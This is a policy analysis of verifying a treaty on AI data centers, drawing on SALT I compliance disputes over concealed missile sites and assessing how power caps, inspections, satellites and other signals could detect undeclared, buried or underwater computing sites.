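Supporters of a power cap can answer that it could be useful without stopping all growth. A site's computing capacity is roughly its power supply multiplied by the computing it gets from each watt, and the cap limits the power supply. Suppose an owner would otherwise expand a site's supply tenfold in five years. With newer chips, the site's computing capacity would grow by a factor of about 105, compared with 12 under the 15 percent cap.

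This argument is stronger for a country than for a single site. Because the draft clauses let owners declare new halls, the cap would affect where computing grew more than how fast. To slow the growth of a country's total capacity, the agreement would need to limit the combined supply of all the country's declared sites.

A national ceiling on power might also keep the balance between two countries fairly steady if both could buy equally good chips. Their computing would grow at the same rate, so a country with twice the electricity would keep roughly twice the capacity. But American export controls are partly meant to keep China from buying the best chips. A country whose chips were three years behind would get only about a quarter as much computing from the same electricity, and might see an equal power limit as a way to preserve its disadvantage.

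The other argument for a power cap is that outsiders might be able to check it, just as the Americans could watch for new silos. But Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell from power consumption alone whether a well-resourced state was training a large model or doing something else.

Negotiators could try to offset better chips by lowering the power cap every year. If computing per watt grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, they would have to cut the permitted power by 37.5 percent annually to hold computing constant, which would reduce a 100-megawatt site to 9.5 megawatts after five years. Few governments would agree to switch off nine-tenths of the supply to their largest data centers. They might more readily accept a two-year agreement. Newer chips would increase computing by a factor of about 2.6 in that time, and the parties could then set a new limit based on the chips in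 use. To hold computing steady for longer, they would have to limit the chips and let someone inside to count them.

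## Whether protective work can be told apart from hiding

An outside observer can judge a data center by its power lines and cooling equipment only while they are visible, and protective work tends to cover things up. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem with missile silos in the 1970s. In two of their longest arguments under SALT I, one side did work intended to make its missile bases harder to destroy, and the other suspected that the work was hiding or disguising something illegal.

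The fullest public account of these arguments is a State Department report from July 1979, "Compliance With SALT I Agreements", which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with its hearing that September. The Carter administration was asking the Senate to approve SALT II at the time, so it had a reason to make the compliance record look good. But the minutes of a private meeting under Ford match most of the report's facts and show that officials were worried about the same cases.

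### Control centers that looked like launchers

In 1973 American intelligence found that the Soviet Union was building extra silos of a new design at its missile bases. If the silos were for ICBMs, they broke the ban on new launchers. Nixon raised them with Brezhnev in Washington that June, according to a Defense Department paper attached to *SALT Compliance* (1976), a memorandum by Connor, a member of Ford's White House staff. The Soviets replied that the silos were hardened launch control centers, the rooms from which crews fire missiles.

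The Heritage Foundation reported in a 1978 study that the Soviets were building about 150 of these silos, but the figure seems to have begun as a projection. The Defense Department wrote that there could be about 150 if the Soviets followed the same pattern at all their ICBM bases, and Colby gave Ford the same explanation. The State Department's report gives no figure.

American officials found the Soviet explanation plausible. Duckett told the National Security Council in March 1975 that the CIA had always believed the silos were control centers. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that the Soviets had added tunnels, underground buildings and a lot of electronics, which would have been an expensive way to disguise cheating. Colby thought the Soviets might even have moved the later silos closer to the old control centers to reassure the Americans.

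Nobody could rule out that the Soviets would convert the silos later. Colby estimated that they could tear out the equipment and install a missile in about six months. Senator Jackson accepted that the silos were control centers but wanted proof that they would never become launchers, and Colby admitted that he could not provide it. The United States suggested that the Soviets destroy the old control centers or fit the new ones with a different door, but the Soviets showed little interest. In early 1977 the United States closed the matter because the Soviets were using the silos as control centers, but it reserved the right to reopen it.

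The Heritage Foundation thought it unlikely that the Soviets would risk installing 150 illegal missiles. It objected instead that the State Department had not established whether the Soviets had dismantled the old control centers. This was reasonable, because a base that still had its old center could have done without the new one and put a missile in it.

A hardened equipment room beside a data hall would raise similar doubts, and a rival would have less warning than the Americans did. An owner could probably fill a finished room with servers in weeks without changing the outside.

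### Shelters over the Minuteman silos

The most serious Soviet complaint was about American hardening. From 1962 to 1972, crews building and upgrading Minuteman silos had worked under shelters of 300 or 700 square feet. When they began to harden the silos, they brought in prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet, nearly four times the size of the largest old ones. Workers needed the shelters to provide suitable conditions for welding and for curing and bonding concrete. The larger shelters were introduced in 1973 according to the State Department, or in 1972 according to the paper that Connor forwarded.

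Only four to twelve of the large shelters were in place at any time, among 1,000 Minuteman silos. Each stayed up for 10 days to four weeks, depending on the weather. The Soviets complained about them through diplomatic channels in 1973 and in the Standing Consultative Commission in January 1975, arguing that they could count as deliberate concealment. The Americans answered that the shelters were only for protection from the weather.

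In private, some Americans were less comfortable with the shelters. Kissinger told the National Security Council that they made him uneasy and said of the Soviets, "If we saw them doing it, all hell would break loose." Brown offered to modify the shelters so that crews could remove the roofs in daylight and good weather, leaving each silo open to view for 12 hours a day. He put the cost at about $750,000. Iklé thought the Air Force could do without the shelters, though Brown expected the hardening program to last until 1982.

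According to the State Department's report, the two governments confirmed that neither should use shelters that impeded verification, and in early 1977 the United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half. The smaller shelters would still have been about twice the size of the largest ones from before 1973, and the Soviets said they still blocked the view. The report does not mention roofs that came off.

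The complaint became more important during the SALT II negotiations. SALT I had let the Americans replace single-warhead Minuteman IIs with multiple-warhead Minuteman IIIs, so a shelter that hid the replacement did not hide a violation. But SALT II would limit the number of launchers for multiple-warhead missiles. In November 1978 the Soviets said they had trouble telling the two kinds of Minuteman silo apart and that the shelters made this worse. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, shortly before the two sides wrote the ban on such shelters into SALT II.

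Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the shelters were the only real and legitimate concern the Soviets had raised. The American explanation was probably true, since the shelters went up during a real hardening program and came down within weeks. But the Soviets could not confirm it from above, and the Americans needed six years to find an answer the Soviets would accept.

### Covered shipyards and test ranges

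American complaints about Soviet covers began with what the State Department described as a substantial increase in concealment around Soviet strategic weapons in 1974. The concealment did not prevent the United States from checking compliance with SALT I, but officials feared that it would if it kept growing.

According to the paper Connor forwarded, the United States gave three examples in the Commission in early 1975. The Soviets had concealed activities at missile test ranges, apparently during flight tests of a new mobile ICBM. They had also covered equipment at a missile defense test range, and they were covering sections of submarine hulls during construction. The Soviets replied that none of this broke the agreements and that there was no expanding pattern. They said they had always built submarines this way and that American shipyards also used covers extensively.

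Kissinger had made the same point to Ford, remarking that the United States also built its submarines in sheds. Duckett noted that nets like those at the test range predated SALT I, so the Soviets could call them an existing practice. Colby showed Ford a photograph of a rubber dummy submarine that had bent in the middle, but Kissinger did not know what rule it would violate. In April 1975 the United States concluded that some earlier practices had stopped and that concealment was no longer expanding, and closed the discussion.

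The Americans had based their complaint on the increase in concealment because the agreement exempted "current" practices. The Heritage Foundation thought this exemption "virtually invites circumvention". It reported canvas covers and planking at a submarine yard on the Kola Peninsula and similar efforts at Khabarovsk in Siberia. It also asked whether "no expanding pattern" meant some of the concealment was continuing. The minutes and the Defense Department paper suggest it was, since they mention an end to only some practices.

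The covered shipyards did less harm than this might suggest, because a new submarine's launchers entered the count when it left port for sea trials, and the Americans could see it then. Accelerators can be used without ever leaving a data center, so an agreement could not count them in the same way.

In early 1977 the United States saw a large net over a test silo that the Soviets were converting. American officials argued that the net could keep them from checking whether the silo was growing beyond the permitted size. The Soviets denied that the Interim Agreement applied to this work but later removed the net. The Heritage Foundation suspected that they removed it because they had finished the tests they wanted to hide. That is possible, but the same explanation would fit any case in which the Soviets stopped a practice after a complaint.

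### Old launchers dismantled late

The clearest Soviet lapse involved dismantling old launchers, not covers. Once the Soviet Union had more than 740 launchers on submarines, it had to dismantle an old launcher for each additional one. Under procedures that took effect in July 1974, it had to finish the work within four months after the new submarine left for sea trials.

In 1975 American analysts expected the Soviets to report that they were six launchers over 740. The Soviets reported that they were 23 over. Raymond McCrory, a CIA official, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that his colleagues checked the Soviet figure and found it correct. The Soviets had already begun dismantling 34 old launchers, so they were not in violation. Without the Soviet declaration, the analysts might have kept using the wrong number for some time.

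By early 1976 the Soviets had 51 launchers to dismantle. Before the Americans could complain, the Soviets admitted that they had missed the deadline for 41 of them. They promised to finish by 1 June and agreed that no more submarines with replacement launchers would begin sea trials until then. According to the State Department, they met both conditions.

The columnist Jack Anderson, drawing on CIA documents, wrote in 1979 that the work had lasted until October. The CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* shows that some work was unfinished that month. Of the 67 launchers that the Soviets should have completely dismantled by early October 1976, at least 39 met the full requirements. Work on another 20 was essentially complete, but some equipment and dismantled parts were still at the sites. The state of the remaining launchers, as many as eight, is less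 certain. The October total seems to include launchers that had come due since the spring, so it does not prove that the Soviets broke their June promise.

Graybeal called the missed deadline a violation of the Commission's procedures and the only clear violation he knew of. McCrory had no evidence that the Soviets had ever had more working launchers than the Interim Agreement allowed. The State Department acknowledged "minor procedural discrepancies" at some sites but said the Soviets could not fire missiles from those launchers or quickly put them back into service. Graybeal thought tracking the last details at almost completely dismantled sites wasted intelligence resources.

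### The other complaints and how the Commission handled them

Officials from several American agencies reviewed the intelligence before the president decided whether to raise a case. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, said that compliance questions took up only a small part of the Commission's time. The Soviets insisted on raising about as many of these questions as the Americans did. Graybeal thought they had brought up some old American launchers partly to match the number of American complaints, so the number of complaints is weak evidence of which side was cheating.

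The following table covers the remaining cases in the State Department's report, apart from the SS-19. Most concern the ABM Treaty.

| Complaint | Raised by | Reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| An air-defense radar, the SA-5, seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles in tests | United States, 1975 | The radar was taking measurements at a test range, which the treaty allowed | The activity stopped soon afterward |
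| The Soviets reported dismantling extra test launchers for missile defenses but had not followed every step | United States | None given in the State Department's report | The launchers were already out of use; the United States asked for accurate notices |
| A new missile-defense radar appeared on the Kamchatka Peninsula | United States, 1975 | A test range already existed there when the treaty was signed | The Soviets confirmed that they had only two such ranges |
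| The United States had not fully dismantled 177 old Atlas and Titan I launchers | Soviet Union, 1975 | They had been out of service since 1966 | Discussion ended in mid-1975, and SALT II excluded them |
| The United States was building a large radar on Shemya Island, Alaska | Soviet Union, 1975 | It was for verification, early warning and tracking objects in space | The United States believed it had removed the concern |
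| The United States had left out a step in dismantling a missile-defense site in Montana | Soviet Union | American officials showed photographs from before and after the work | Apparently resolved |
| American early-warning radars could support a nationwide missile defense | Soviet Union, 1978 | The United States supplied technical details | The Soviets took note of the explanation |
| American newspapers were reporting on the Commission's private business | Soviet Union, 1975 | The United States distinguished official statements from press speculation | The Soviets complained again in 1978, then let it drop |

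The SA-5 case shows how a country can use an exemption to justify tests that another country objects to. In 1972 the United States stated what it would regard as testing a radar for missile defense, and exempted radars used for safety or measurement at test ranges. The Soviets later said they had used the SA-5 for measurement. The Heritage Foundation noted that the Soviets had carried out more than a dozen tests before the Americans complained, and thought that was enough to collect the information they wanted.

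Some suspicious events turned out to be accidents. In late 1975 an American early-warning satellite detected bright sources of energy in the Soviet Union, and officials wondered whether the Soviets were using lasers to blind it. They concluded that the sources were fires along broken gas pipelines and did not raise a complaint. The Heritage Foundation reported that military analysts found this explanation unconvincing.

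### Two readings of the record

The State Department and its critics agreed on most of these facts but drew different conclusions. Buchheim wrote that in every case either the Soviets had stopped what they were doing or the Americans had learned enough to stop worrying. Laird, by then out of office, wrote in *Reader's Digest* that the Soviets had committed repeated and flagrant violations. The Heritage Foundation accepted that many of the Soviet actions were legal but thought they showed a habit of testing every loophole. It wanted the side that covered something up to have to prove its innocence.

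The State Department had the better case that the Soviets had not cheated on the number of launchers. After seven years, the critics could point to missed deadlines and unexplained covers, but not to an illegal missile in a silo. But the critics were right that the agreement made it hard to tell covers with a legitimate purpose from covers that hid violations. In several cases the Americans were satisfied only because the activity stopped, and they never learned for certain what it had been.

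The parties to a data center agreement would also have less time to resolve such doubts. The argument over the control centers lasted about four years, but the delay did little damage because each silo still held only one missile. Over a similar period, newer chips could increase a data center's capacity to more than six times the original.

Officials also disagreed about whether clearer wording would have helped. Schlesinger told the National Security Council that future agreements needed much more precision. Graybeal agreed that the two sides must define what they were limiting, but he thought it wise to leave "deliberate concealment" fairly general. The Soviets would have learned from a precise definition what they could still hide, and perhaps also what American sensors could see. A data center agreement could list the equipment that must stay in view and also include a general ban on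 concealment, to cover methods the negotiators had not thought of.

### Hiding the missile but showing the number

By 1979 the United States was itself planning to protect missiles by hiding them. The Air Force no longer trusted hardened silos to survive a first strike, so it wanted to move its new MX missiles among many shelters to keep the Soviets from knowing which shelters to attack. The Heritage Foundation's *Insuring Survivability* called this a "deceptive basing mode". The Congressional Budget Office (1979) examined how the Soviets might respond and the plan's long-term cost.

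The version Carter chose in September 1979 had 200 missiles and 4,600 shelters, or 23 for each missile. An attacker would have to hit all 23 shelters to be sure of destroying one missile, and would need 4,600 warheads to be sure of destroying all 200, even if every warhead worked.

But the shelters that hid a missile's location could also hide extra missiles. If the Air Force had secretly put a second missile in each group of shelters, it would have doubled the force without changing anything visible from above. The planners therefore wanted Soviet satellites to be able to count the missiles before crews hid them. Crews would assemble each missile in the open, take it along a special road to its group of shelters, and then close off the group so that another missile could not enter unnoticed. They could also open panels in the shelter roofs so that satellites could photograph the inside.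 If the photographs revealed which shelter held the missile, the crews would have to move it again.

The United States argued that the launcher would move with the missile, so the shelters were not new fixed launchers. An agreement covering such a system would still have needed more detailed verification procedures than any the two sides had negotiated. Ronald Reagan abandoned the plan in 1981, so nobody found out whether the Soviets would have trusted the count.

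The method depended on watching a few large objects at a point they all had to pass. Accelerators are small enough to arrive in ordinary trucks, and in satellite images they would look the same as other deliveries. The nearest equivalent would be to count them as they leave the factory, as Scher and colleagues propose. If an agreement relied on satellites, the parties would have to watch the large transformers and cooling units outside the building instead.

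### When the protected part is the evidence

SALT I offers no direct guidance on cooling equipment, so the rest of the argument is inference. Many data centers remove heat with rows of fans and chillers on the roof or in a yard beside the building. Seen from above, this equipment helps distinguish a data center from a warehouse and gives a rough idea of how much power the site uses. It is also fragile, and a data hall without cooling soon has to shut down. Covering the servers with three meters of concrete would therefore not protect the site very well if the chillers were left outside.

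Hardening a silo was easier to reconcile with verification, because the silo was visible again once the shelter came off. A roof over a data center's chillers would be permanent and would hide the equipment an observer most needed to see. The observer might be unable to tell from the roof whether the owner meant to protect the chillers or to hide them.

The need for air limits what an owner can cover. A 100-megawatt site that gave off all its heat to air, warming the air by 15 degrees Celsius, would need about 5,500 cubic meters of air a second. If the air moved at five meters a second, the cover would need about 1,100 square meters of openings for intake and at least as much for exhaust. A sealed bunker could not work this way, but angled slats or netting could let air through and still hide the number of cooling units. A site beside a river might not need fans, since about 2.4 cubic meters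 of water a second, warmed by 10 degrees, would carry away the same heat.

An exemption for current practice, like the one in Article V, would have to allow the ordinary roofs that already hide the chips. Some owners also screen their cooling equipment to reduce noise or improve the view from the street, and they could call a taller screen an existing practice, as the Soviets did with their shipyard covers.

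The negotiators could prevent some of these arguments by having each government attach dated photographs of its listed sites to its declaration, showing which equipment was in the open and which was already under cover. If an owner later covered something that had been visible, a rival could use the photographs to prove that the practice was new, without searching old satellite images. This would put the burden of explanation on the owner, as the Heritage Foundation wanted for missiles.

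### Notices, time limits, open periods and visits

Advance notice would be the easiest remedy. The draft clauses let an owner strengthen a roof without telling anyone, but they should require notice when the work will cover power or cooling equipment. The rival could then photograph the equipment beforehand and compare it with what was there afterward. The Soviet report of 23 launchers shows that an honest notice can correct a rival's mistake. But a dishonest owner would also send a notice, so the notice would be useful only if the rival could check the result.

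A time limit on covers would make that check possible. The Minuteman shelters stayed up for four weeks at most, which would be a reasonable starting point for a data center, with extensions for bad weather. An owner could still use a crane to install a new chiller well within four weeks, but the chiller would be there when the cover came off. A time limit would not solve the problem of permanent roofs.

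For permanent protection, the agreement could require open periods like those Brown proposed for the Minuteman shelters. An owner might build a cover with sliding panels and open it for a few hours when the other side asked. This should work better for cooling equipment than it did for some of the things the Soviets hid. When the Soviets removed one net at a test range, the Americans saw only an empty enclosure, because whatever had been underneath was movable. An owner could not easily disconnect several dozen chillers from their pipes and move them before opening the cover.

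Open periods would be least reliable in a crisis. An owner who expected an attack would keep the panels shut, and the rival would lose its view just when it was most suspicious. An agreement could let an owner postpone an opening by a week or two, but a government that feared for its data centers might ignore the deadline.

Nets against small drones need not hide as much as a solid roof does. A coarse net of thin cord blocks little of the view from above, while a camouflage net blocks nearly all of it. The agreement could permit nets over cooling equipment if the units underneath stayed visible, and require that samples be tested before installation. Such a net would not stop a bomb, so owners worried about more than drones would still want a solid roof.

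Owners could also supply photographs of what is underneath, as the Americans did to settle the complaint about the Montana site. That worked for a small dispute over a site the United States had already given up. A rival would be less willing to trust pictures of a working data center, since the owner could leave some equipment out of the frame.

On-site inspection would settle more questions than any of these measures. When Clements suggested offering the Soviets inspection of the Minuteman shelters, Kissinger wanted to save it for something more important. A data center agreement would have a stronger reason to use inspection, because concrete might permanently hide some cooling equipment. Inspectors could count the cooling units, read their rated capacity and check the main power supply without entering the data halls or seeing any code. They could find out whether the new roof covered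 100 or 200 megawatts of cooling, though not which chips the owner was using. An owner who refused inspection could still protect the servers, but would have to leave the chillers where satellites could see them.

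## Whether undeclared and buried data centers can be found

Notices, photographs and visits can settle a rival's doubts about a data center only if the rival knows where it is. The draft clauses require governments to declare their sites, but a government could cheat by leaving one off the list. Whether it did would depend largely on how likely its rival was to find the site. Public research suggests that a rival would probably notice a large undeclared data center that nobody had tried to hide, but could easily miss a small one. It is much less certain how well a government could hide a large one.

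### How small a data center satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find most data centers larger than about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if their owners have not deliberately hidden them. Detection becomes much harder below that size because the cooling equipment starts to look like that of other buildings.

A 10-megawatt data center can fit on about 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field. It usually needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which few buildings that small have. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. The table shows what an analyst might confuse with data centers of three different sizes.

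| Capacity | Usual cooling equipment | Where else that equipment is common | Who else uses that much power around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents (10 megawatts) | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings | Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents (1 megawatt) | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices | Large hospitals, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges |
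| 100 H100-equivalents (0.1 megawatts) | Packaged air conditioners | 43 percent of US commercial buildings | Millions of mid-size US businesses |

In 2025, Joshua Clymer published the main test behind the 10-megawatt figure. It used a classifier, a program that judges from satellite images whether a building is a data center. The classifier recognized every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the two 0.5-megawatt sites was a university cluster.

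Four sites are too few to establish a threshold. A program that could recognize half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about one time in 16. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true threshold may be below 10. The draft clauses' 5-megawatt threshold falls in that gap. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

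Recognizing a data center in a photograph is easier than finding one in an unfamiliar country. An analyst searching China would have to cover about 9.6 million square kilometers. Commercial images start at roughly $15 per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, so a complete set would cost at least $144 million. A major government could afford that, and has its own satellites. Telling data centers apart from other buildings would be harder. If a program wrongly flagged one building in every hundred, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms in a country with a million large buildings.

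The Federation of American Scientists study focuses on data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and have no clear visual signs. In images with half-meter resolution, an analyst can often pick out substations, cooling towers and rows of backup generators. Trucks and loading bays suggest that a large building is a warehouse. But layouts vary widely, and in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, the substation may be indoors. Epoch AI, a research group that maps data centers from public sources, warns that the many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing, as quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

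The amount of computing that satellites can miss will also grow as chips improve. At the rate that Scher and Thiergart cite, a 10-megawatt site with the newest chips could hold about 105,000 H100-equivalents after five years. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, projects the same trend at one of Google's sites, from an estimated 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt (199,000 on 237 megawatts) to about 2,300 per megawatt in 2028 (904,000 on 395 megawatts).

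### Chips that nobody has located

Analysts can also start from the number of chips manufactured. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, and attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

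The limit is too high to be very useful. If each chip drew as much power as an H100, a million chips at one site would need about 1,000 megawatts, the output of a large nuclear reactor. A government would struggle to hide a site that size, so the practical limit on a single cluster is probably much lower.

The estimate also assumes that the known owners are honest. If a government ordered one of its companies to move chips to a secret site, the chips would still count as traced. For most chips, Epoch AI knows the owner but not the building. It has matched only 15 percent of the chips, or about 3 million, to particular sites. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds these sites through news reports, satellite images and its own earlier research, then estimates their capacity from images, permits and company disclosures.

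The other 85 percent may not be especially hard to find, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites. But public sources are weakest in China, where the US government would most want good information. Epoch AI's *Coverage* estimates that in early 2025 its catalog of AI clusters covered 43 percent of Meta's computing power but only about 2 percent of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls its title question unanswered and tries to answer it both by counting the chips China has obtained and by estimating how many its AI companies would need to train and run their models. A treaty partner could make both estimates, and a large gap between them would be a reason to look for hidden sites.

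Permit documents can sometimes reveal a data center before anyone builds it. *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, from Tom's Hardware, reports on a Bloomberg analysis which found that some operators had named the chips they wanted in their permit documents, even though American export rules barred Nvidia from selling them to China. Split evenly, the 115,000 chips would come to about 3,000 per site, or roughly 3 megawatts, the size that Clymer's program missed. But a government hiding a site from a treaty partner would probably not publish its permits.

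Smuggling makes sales records less reliable. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The Chinese government may well know where many of these chips are and could declare them. But its rival would have trouble checking the declaration against Nvidia's records, which would show a different buyer. Epoch AI's estimate would also be of limited help, because the top of its range is more than five times the bottom.

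The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic about what cooperating governments could find. In July 2026 it published a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and audit chip companies together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, partly because most are in enormous data centers and customer records would help locate the rest.

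A reader's comment on *Plan A*, a follow-up post by the AI Futures Project, quotes a related estimate. If China competently diverted chips for a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing (an 80 percent range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of one million is about 5 percent of that count. It is higher partly because they used public information, while the scenario assumes that investigators can see company records. The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and are still very uncertain.

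### What a hidden site could compute

How much a missed site matters depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. The proposed training-run treaties would ban runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP. The table below shows how long hidden sites of different sizes would take to reach each limit, assuming, as before, that 16 H100s take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Hidden capacity | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
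|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

Satellites alone could not enforce the lowest limit, since a site far too small for them to recognize could break it in less than two weeks. The highest limit is more realistic, because a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have to stay hidden for about three years to reach it. Koopmanschap and Barten worry about sites between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide, but they can't rule out that a government could do it, and they note that researchers have barely studied deliberate concealment.

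A secret project might also use its chips for AI research instead of one long training run. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI systems doing AI research would progress about six times more slowly with a tenth of the computing power (80 percent range: 3.5 to 8 times). A small hidden project would therefore fall behind if the declared projects kept advancing, but if the agreement had stopped them, even slow progress in secret could eventually put the cheating country ahead.

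### Signs of an underground site

Burying a data center hides the roof and cooling yard that help identify it in satellite images, but the site still needs connections to the surface. Builders have to remove rock and bring in machines, and the running site needs electricity and must get rid of heat. There is less evidence on how well outsiders could detect these signs than on how well they can detect ordinary data centers.

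Builders would have to remove about 12,000 cubic meters of rock to make an underground 10-megawatt hall with a floor of 2,000 square meters and a ceiling six meters high. That is roughly 31,000 tonnes, or a thousand truckloads, not counting access tunnels. A 100-megawatt site of the same design would yield ten times as much rock. A satellite could photograph the tunnel entrance and the piles of rock, but mines, railways and military bunkers have these too. Scher and Thiergart note that governments already have methods for detecting underground construction, though they may not distinguish a data center from anything else. The methods would also reveal little if the owner used an existing mine.

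The Beijing Military City, a large complex under construction in the Chinese capital, shows how hard it can be to judge what an excavation is for. Webster's *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that the complex could conceal a data center for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people at most tasks. Webster thinks it is probably also a hardened command center. He found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but says that a government with a secret program would hide such evidence. If analysts accept that reasoning, photographs of the surface could not rule out a hidden data center.

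**Power.** Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which would normally require a substation and high-voltage lines. Smaller sites stand out less. A site with 5,000 H100s needs 6 megawatts, which Scher and Thiergart compare to the consumption of about 5,500 American homes.

Utility records could show an unexplained load that hardly changed between day and night, but an outside government would need access to them. Many such loads would also have innocent explanations, such as cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 of these mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A site with its own generators might not appear in the records.

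**Waste heat.** To shed its heat, a buried data center needs the same large air openings or water pipes as one on the surface, and at 100 megawatts these would be conspicuous beside a tunnel. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that the largest data centers are hard to bury, but it is weaker evidence for sites of 5 or 10 megawatts.

Infrared satellites can measure how warm these outlets are. Scher and Thiergart expect a data center to stay within a narrow temperature range throughout the day, because its chips and cooling system run constantly. According to DataCentreNews UK, SatVu, which sells thermal images, says it can show details as small as 3.5 meters by day or night and that a planned group of satellites could revisit a site up to 20 times a day. Frequent images would help analysts distinguish constant heat from heat that follows a factory's working hours, but they would not show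 whether the heat came from accelerators, a bank's servers or other machinery that runs constantly.

A data center's compressors and fans shake the ground slightly, and sensitive instruments can record this vibration along with sound and electromagnetic emissions. Koopmanschap and Barten consider these methods especially helpful for underground sites, where cameras are of little use. But the instruments must be close to the site, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for searching a country. A rival would need the government's permission to place them on its territory, or would have to place them secretly and risk their discovery.

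**Deliveries and spending.** Chips would be easy to miss, because 10,000 H100s fit into about 1,250 ordinary servers, which a few dozen trucks could carry. Larger equipment is easier to trace. Baker and colleagues suggest asking suppliers about their sales, since data centers contain many specialized components besides chips. Scher and Thiergart would look for the spending, because a secret AI project would be very expensive. Both methods work best when the suppliers are foreign, because a country that made its own transformers, chillers and chips could keep most of the records within its borders.

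**People.** Burying a site would probably involve more people than building an ordinary one, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 credited contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The developers' lists probably leave out the workers who built and maintained the data centers.

The more people who know the secret, the more likely it is that one of them will reveal it. If each person independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of 500 people will do so is about 39 percent in one year and 78 percent in three. With 50 people, it is about 5 percent in one year. A government would choose people it trusted and watch them closely, so the true risk per person might be much lower. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to take over some of the work, which would leave fewer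 people who could talk.

Even so, human sources could become more valuable. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but also flood analysts with disinformation and noise. A person who has been inside a tunnel can say what it contains, which none of the other signs can establish. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

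### Underwater sites and ordinary buildings

A government could also put a data center on the seabed, where the water would cool it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether this could support a secret training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents, and concludes that a wealthy state could probably do it, but only at great cost and with long delays.

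Teague and colleagues estimate that the secret training run would need 150 to 200 megawatts, spread over 75 to 100 capsules. Existing underwater data centers are far smaller. Microsoft's Project Natick kept a capsule of 864 servers off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. It drew 240 kilowatts, so the training run would need more than 600 times as much power. Less than 1 percent of Natick's servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. The Chinese company Highlander has a site off Shanghai that was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026, but part of it is above the water.

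They see few obstacles to supplying the power or removing the heat. Maintenance is the main difficulty. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted it 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour. On land, a technician can clean a cable or replace a part, but crews could not repair the existing underwater capsules without raising them. An underwater project would therefore need a lot of spare equipment or a new way to make repairs.

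An underwater data center would be easiest to detect during construction. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure-resistant hulls, and their main shipyards are well known. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables that a large site would need. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can help identify those that stop broadcasting. Baker and colleagues add that a government might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of underwater data centers, whose employees could reveal the project. Analysts would have much less evidence if the ships had finished their work before monitoring began.

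Teague and colleagues expect that once the site was running, its heat would be hard to detect from above except in shallow, calm water. In most coastal waters, it would change the surface temperature by less than it naturally varies. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the site's transformers, but probably only from inside the other country's territorial waters, where ships and wind farms make similar sounds. An agreement could let each side place microphones on the seabed or send underwater vehicles to survey suspicious areas. The heat and sound estimates come from calculations, and the one for sound is uncertain by 15 decibels either way, so field tests could change them considerably.

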